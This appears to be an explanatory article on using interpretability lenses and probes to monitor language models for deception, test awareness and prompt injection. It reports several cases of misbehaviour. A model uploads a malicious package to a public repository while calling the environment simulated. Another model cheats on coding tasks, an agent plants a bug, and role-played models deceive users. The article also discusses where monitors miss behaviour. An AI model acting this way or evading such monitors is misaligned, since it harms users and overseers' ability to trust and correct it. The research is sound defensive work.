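The trajectories were nearly as accurate as the probe and used far fewer numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a trajectory has 192 numbers (six scores at each of 32 layers), while one activation has 4,096. The smaller input helps if storage or training compute matters. But three of the models already gave the right verdict about 90% of the time, and for them the trajectories raised accuracy by about one percentage point or less.

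The large gain for the smallest model may not depend on its intermediate layers. Lee and Yoshinaga found that "True" tended to rise before "False" regardless of the statement, which makes it a default guess. If the smallest model output "True" too often, requiring a higher final score for "True" might have produced part of the same gain. The study compares trajectories with the model's one-word answer, but not with a classifier that uses the final scores behind that answer.

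### Trajectories and the final runner-up tokens

Even when a model's top prediction is "yes", the scores its final distribution gives to the tokens in second, tenth and fiftieth place may reveal a good deal about what the model has processed. These scores can be read without a lens. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) compared them with trajectories to find out how much private information a model's output might leak.

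Three vision-language models were shown pictures of coloured shapes and asked whether a particular object was present. Probes were then trained to recover other facts about the picture, such as the object's size when the question had mentioned only its colour. One probe used the best layer's activation. Another used the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer, 66 to 82 numbers depending on the model. A third used the same number of scores from the final distribution, taking the highest ones.

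The table shows the results for LLaVA-7B. The first three columns give accuracy, with every category weighted equally, and the last gives the average error in counting the other objects.

| What the probe read | Colour | Material | Size | Counting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at the best layer | 81% | 80% | 85% | 0.66 |
| "Yes" and "no" at every layer | 68% | 63% | 76% | 1.19 |
| Same number of final scores | 79% | 71% | 77% | 1.17 |
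| Final "yes" and "no" only | 14% | 52% | 55% | 1.78 |
| Guessing | 12% | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |

The final scores were at least as informative as the trajectory on all four measures. In the other two models, they were also clearly better for colour, though in Qwen3-VL-8B the trajectory was slightly better for counting objects. When Fedzechkina and colleagues added the scores of every spelling of "yes" and "no" to the trajectory, it came much closer to matching the activation. However, a longer list of final scores also came much closer.

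A detector built on trajectories should therefore have to beat one that reads the same number of final runner-up scores. Comparing it with only the model's written answer, or with its top two final scores, makes the intermediate layers look more useful than they are. But the experiment used pictures that the models had no reason to conceal. Gemma's entropy pattern was also much clearer in its middle layer than in its last, so runner-up tokens won't always be an adequate substitute for intermediate layers.

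### The limits of trained probes

Probes are a strong baseline, but they often fail on cases unlike their training data. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained linear probes to detect deception in Gemma 2 9B. They gave the model the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after one to be deceptive, and trained each probe to tell the two conditions apart. They then tested the probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest replies.

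With a standard pair of instructions, the mean AUC was 0.689. The best single probe, which the researchers chose using a small set of held-out examples, raised it to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset from a set aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, raised it to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the test results.

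The standard probe did especially badly on questions where the model knew the facts but was under pressure to lie. Its AUC was 0.374, so it tended to give honest replies higher scores than lies. A probe trained on instructions about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. But when Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of each test dataset, it reached at least 0.993 on the rest of the data in nine of the ten datasets.

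The activations therefore contained enough information to separate these lies from honest replies, but a probe could use it only after training on similar lies. An anomaly detector on trajectories avoids this problem because it isn't trained on lies. It isn't necessarily more reliable on new cases, though, since the entropy detector failed on unfamiliar harmless prompts. Where labelled examples exist, probes can be hard to outperform, as in the collusion experiments by Molinari and Bettineschi.

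### When bad replies are rare

Suppose a detector catches 95% of bad replies and raises a false alarm on 1% of good ones. If one reply in 10,000 is bad, a million replies would include 100 bad ones and 999,900 good ones. The detector would raise 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false.

In general, if a share $r$ of replies is bad, and the detector flags a share $d$ of the bad replies and a share $f$ of the good ones, the share of alarms that are true is

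$$\frac{rd}{rd + (1-r)f}.$$

For half of the alarms to be true in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095%, or one false alarm per 10,500 good replies.

The example is also generous to the detector. If the scores of good and bad cases follow bell curves of equal width, the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate is

$$d = \Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}) - 2.33\big),$$

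where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. A detection rate of 95% would require an AUC of about 0.9975. The detectors in the easiest prompt-injection tests come close to that. An AUC of 0.94, like the entropy detector's on Llama and Qwen, would mean catching about 45% of bad cases. An AUC of 0.81, like that of the lens features on TriviaQA, would mean catching about 14%. Real scores needn't follow bell curves, so these are only rough conversions.

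Most of these tests are also too small to establish a very low false-alarm rate. If a detector raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or about 3,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms, and those prompts would have to resemble the ones the detector would process in use.

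## How could overseers use these readings, and what limits them?

Overseers could use the readings to suggest explanations during an audit, explain an incident afterwards, or raise alarms on live traffic. Mistakes do much less harm in an audit, where a wrong suggestion wastes about an hour of an auditor's time, than on live traffic, where a monitor can raise thousands of false alarms.

### Suggesting explanations during an audit

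An auditor often starts with a transcript in which a model behaved oddly, without knowing why it did so. An appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test of whether the J-lens helps an automated auditor in this position. The auditor, Claude Opus 4.6, received transcripts also produced by Opus 4.6, along with claims about what the model had represented at the time. It could request a reading at any token position before deciding whether each claim was true. Another language model graded the answers out of ten, half for correctness and half for the quality of the evidence.

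Gurnee and colleagues compared three tools on 18 claims about six transcripts. The J-lens gave the top 25 tokens at layer 71 on their 0–100 layer scale. The other two tools were sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in a paragraph.

| Transcript | What Opus 4.6 did | J-lens score compared with NLA score |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail test | Declined to blackmail an executive and never mentioned a test | Similar |
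| Poetry | Rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit" | Similar |
| Faulty calculator | Reported the right answer, 491, after the calculator returned 492 | Similar |
| Geometry problem | Kept deriving 24 but answered 48 | Similar |
| Reward for even numbers | Answered 42 when the user asked for an odd number | 4.5 and 10.0 |
| Late-night message in English | Replied in Russian | 6.0 and 9.9 |

The J-lens also did modestly better than the sparse autoencoders on four claims and worse on one.

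In the even-number case, one claim concerned whether the model registered that it had achieved a hidden goal and suspected a test. The J-lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the auditor called weak and ambiguous evidence. In the Russian case, the claim was that the model represented the user as Russian before reaching the word "vodka", the first cultural clue. The J-lens showed nothing specifically Russian that early, so the auditor rejected the claim.

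The auditor may have been right to reject it, because the "correct" answers came from earlier work with NLAs. The test therefore measures how well each tool reproduces what NLAs had found, on transcripts where they had found something. It also never tested the auditor with the transcript alone. An auditor who reads that a calculator returned 492 and the model reported 491 can guess a good deal without a lens. The result is decent evidence that the J-lens can replace a more resource-intensive tool for some questions, but not that either tool improves an audit.

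Nanda thinks the J-lens is clearly useful for generating hypotheses and less useful for confirming them. He would run it early in an investigation and treat anything interesting as some evidence, but not conclusive. He expects many false positives, both from errors in the method and from people misreading its output, and wouldn't be surprised if it failed to help in a given case. He also suggests having a language model, rather than a person, search the top ten tokens from every position.

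A study of one sparse-autoencoder feature shows how a reading can lead to a proper test. The feature responded most strongly to technical prose, such as a passage about measuring the expansion of the universe, so an auditor might have labelled it "technical writing". When Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the feature's direction, the top words included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". This suggested that the feature detects fabricated content, and it did respond to hoax science papers. Most of the evidence came from a further experiment, in which the researchers suppressed the feature while Claude read the blackmail scenario. Claude wrote that the scenario was a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28.

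Laboratories already use related tools before releasing a model. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published in February 2026, names sparse-autoencoder features, attribution graphs (diagrams of how features influence one another) and activation oracles (models that answer questions about activations) as practical tools in its alignment assessment. The J-lens appeared later, in July. Nanda thinks it is worth replicating for audits of Google's Gemini.

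### Explaining an incident afterwards

After an incident, investigators want to know whether the model had a benign reason for what it did. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public Python software repository, while repeatedly calling the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. The investigators wanted to know whether it believed the internet was simulated.

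The template lens, which matches activations to whole words, detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text. About 70% of these readings would therefore have appeared anyway, and hedging does not show that the model believed the systems were real. NLAs provided similar tentative evidence. Their descriptions indicated that the environment was real for 44 of the 234 actions for which the model's reasoning described it as simulated.

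Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own. Its investigators put more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

Rerunning the model on edited transcripts was more informative. Just before the model committed to the upload, the investigators added evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the exercise about as often as before, in roughly 45% of reruns. It stopped pursuing the original upload only when a line of output stated outright that the host was on the public internet. So even if the lens had found genuine doubt, doubt alone wouldn't have stopped the model, which matters more to an overseer than whether the doubt was there.

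### Raising alarms on live traffic

Written reasoning can mislead monitors as well as investigators. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and these missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor that reads activations wouldn't depend on the model's written account in the same way. However, Anthropic's new live blocking monitors reliably caught the same behaviour, so reading activations isn't the only remedy.

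A monitor for live traffic has to be cheap. If a model has $L$ layers and vectors of $d$ numbers, processing one token takes roughly $24Ld^2$ arithmetic operations. Reading one layer with the J-lens takes $2d^2$ operations to apply the Jacobian and $2dV$ to score a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. Reading $K$ layers therefore adds

$$\frac{K(2d^2 + 2dV)}{24Ld^2} = \frac{K(d+V)}{12Ld}$$

to the cost of generating each token. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, this is about 17% for one layer and 87% for five.

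Most of that cost comes from scoring the whole vocabulary, so a monitor can watch a short list of words instead. If $e_w$ is the row of the unembedding for word $w$, the program computes the word's J-lens direction once, in advance, and compares each new activation with it:

$$s_{\ell}(w) = (J_{\ell}^{\top}e_w)\cdot h_{\ell}.$$

For a list of $C$ words, the added computation falls to $KC/(12Ld)$. Watching 1,000 words at five layers adds 1.7% to GPT-2 Medium's computation, and would add less than 0.1% in a model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers. In practice, the slowdown can be larger because each extra operation has a fixed overhead. Even a 100-word list slowed generation in GPT-2 Medium by about 1.2%.

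The program should compare these raw scores with a threshold rather than convert them into probabilities. Probabilities over a list of violent words add up to one even when the user is asking about the weather, so at least one violent word would always look fairly likely.

Choosing which words to score is harder than computing the scores. Gurnee and colleagues applied their two-word score for test awareness to seven alignment evaluations, nine capability evaluations and ordinary use. Some evaluations, including the blackmail test, scored far above ordinary use, but six of the 16 didn't score above ordinary Claude.ai conversations. Claude may not have recognised those six as tests, or the score may have failed to detect that it did. Either way, no threshold on this score would reliably separate tests from real conversations.

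Because harmful replies are rare, even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms, so it matters what happens after an alarm. Gurnee and colleagues propose using the J-lens to flag transcripts for review, not to block replies. Anthropic ran a similar two-stage search for further incidents, using text instead of activations. The first stage checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents, but no others as severe. Nearly every flag was a false alarm by that standard, but the search was workable because a model did the reviewing.

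A lens score could be the first stage of such a search, but it would have to miss very little, since nobody reviews a transcript that the first stage doesn't flag. An earlier Anthropic search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which included the fourth incident.

### Fitting a lens and getting access

Fitting a J-lens to GPT-2 Medium on a single L4, a modest data-centre chip, takes about 22 seconds per prompt, or a little over six hours for 1,000 prompts. Fitting one to the 397-billion-parameter model that Nanda's team used took about an hour with four prompts on eight H200 chips. At that rate, ten prompts would take two and a half hours and 1,000 would take more than ten days.

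Ten prompts are probably enough for a first look. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so using 1,000 instead of 10 cuts it about tenfold, but this improved the readings on Claude only modestly. Nanda found that a coding agent could implement the method fairly well from the paper, though he strongly recommends testing the lens on questions that the model can answer without writing out its reasoning.

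Access is a bigger obstacle than cost for most people. Using a lens requires the model's activations, and fitting the J-lens also requires backpropagating through the model. A customer who only sends prompts to a company's server and receives text can do neither. Developers can do both with their own models, and so can anyone with enough hardware if the model's weights are public. Gurnee and colleagues released their code, and the website Neuronpedia hosts ready-made lenses for open models.

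Outside evaluators of a closed model depend on its developer for access to its activations. For example, Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so outsiders can check how the company interpreted the text, but they can't check the lens results without the model's activations.

### What the readings miss

The J-lens shows only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and an observer has to notice that they belong together. A plan whose main idea has no one-word name might not show up clearly.

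The J-lens can miss concepts that have no single token in a model's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, such as those meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence". Nanda, Blank and Bhatia found that these tokens tended to appear in the J-lens readings when a text was ambiguous, as in puns and crossword clues. Qwen normally recognises "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun, but when the researchers steered it away from these tokens, it praised eggs as a healthy breakfast instead. The finding is preliminary, and ablating the tokens had little effect. But if Qwen does represent "I need to work out what this means", models with mainly English vocabularies may do the same without any token to reveal it. Other languages are also worth including in a word list. When Claude Opus 4.5 read the planted search results, the J-lens showed the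 Chinese character for "fake" as well as the English word.

A monitor gets little useful information from the J-lens in the first third of the layers, but it can still act on readings from later layers before the model writes the token. Fitting the lens on more prompts is unlikely to improve the early readings much, because it reduces random error but not the error from using a linear map. In GPT-2 Medium, the random error was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20.

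A more serious gap is that well-practised behaviour may not depend on the readable part of an activation. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position, across many layers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed 14 kinds of task. Its accuracy on two-step factual questions fell to almost zero, and it became much worse than the smaller, unmodified Claude Haiku 4.5 at translating, summarising and writing sonnets. But it was almost as good as before at multiple-choice exams, judging whether a text was positive or negative, and finding an answer in a passage.

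If a model can do those tasks without the readable part, it might also carry out a harmful habit without it, provided training had reinforced the habit often enough. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility and don't claim that J-lens monitoring is sufficient. No experiment has yet shown a harmful habit that the lens can't read, and there is some evidence against the possibility. Words like "trick" still appeared in the readings of the model trained to cheat on coding tasks, even though it had plenty of practice. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods of studying a model's internals are sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

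A new plan that takes several steps is more likely to be readable, either in the activations or in the text. The ablation lowered Sonnet's performance on school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. The written steps seem to have replaced some of what it would otherwise have had to keep in its activations. Nanda therefore sees the J-lens as a complement to reading a model's written reasoning, and expects it to matter more as models do more of their work before they write anything.

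False positives are the least-measured limit. Role-play, fiction and words from the prompt can all produce suspicious readings, and some top-ranked tokens make no sense to the researchers. Gurnee and colleagues haven't measured how often that happens, and they don't know whether such tokens are noise, fragments of concepts without a one-word name, or real content that nobody has recognised.

### Readings that move with training

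Training can change the readings even if it doesn't use them. If a model reasons with representations of text it might produce, changing how it would answer a question should also change how it behaves when nobody asks that question. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

They took 10,000 tasks from the environments used in training, had Claude Haiku 4.5 begin each one, and stopped it partway through. At that point they added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" Haiku then wrote a reflection with the help of 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers deleted the principles and trained Haiku to produce the reflection without them. If $x$ is the unfinished task, $q$ the question and $r$ the reflection, training minimised

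$$-\sum_{t} \log p(r_t \mid x, q, r_{<t}).$$

The sum covers only the words of the reflection, so Haiku never practised handling the task itself more honestly.

The researchers then tested Haiku without asking it to reflect. In 27 transcripts, an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one, and Haiku had to write a progress summary. In 100 role-plays, Haiku had a hidden instruction to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to increase a lawyer's fees. The table shows average dishonesty scores, from 0 for openly admitting the deception to 1 for fully going along with it. For the last two columns, the researchers ablated the J-lens directions for words about ethics and reflection that had become more prominent after training.

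| Test | Original | Trained | Original, words ablated | Trained, words ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the readings before Haiku began its reply. In the planted-bug test, ablating 176 such words removed most of the improvement and had no effect on the original model, so the new content probably caused most of it. The result for hidden instructions is less clear, because the trained model was still much more honest than the original when the words were ablated in both, so much of the improvement didn't depend on them. Nanda likes the experiment but doesn't count it as strong support for the paper's account of how models reason, because other theories could have motivated the same training.

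A monitor's thresholds and comparison readings can go out of date whenever developers train the model further. A word like "honestly" may become more common because of what the model has learned to say about itself, so developers would need to recheck how well the word predicts honest behaviour. In this experiment the training target was the text of the reflections, not the readings, but any signal that developers use as a training target may stop being informative.
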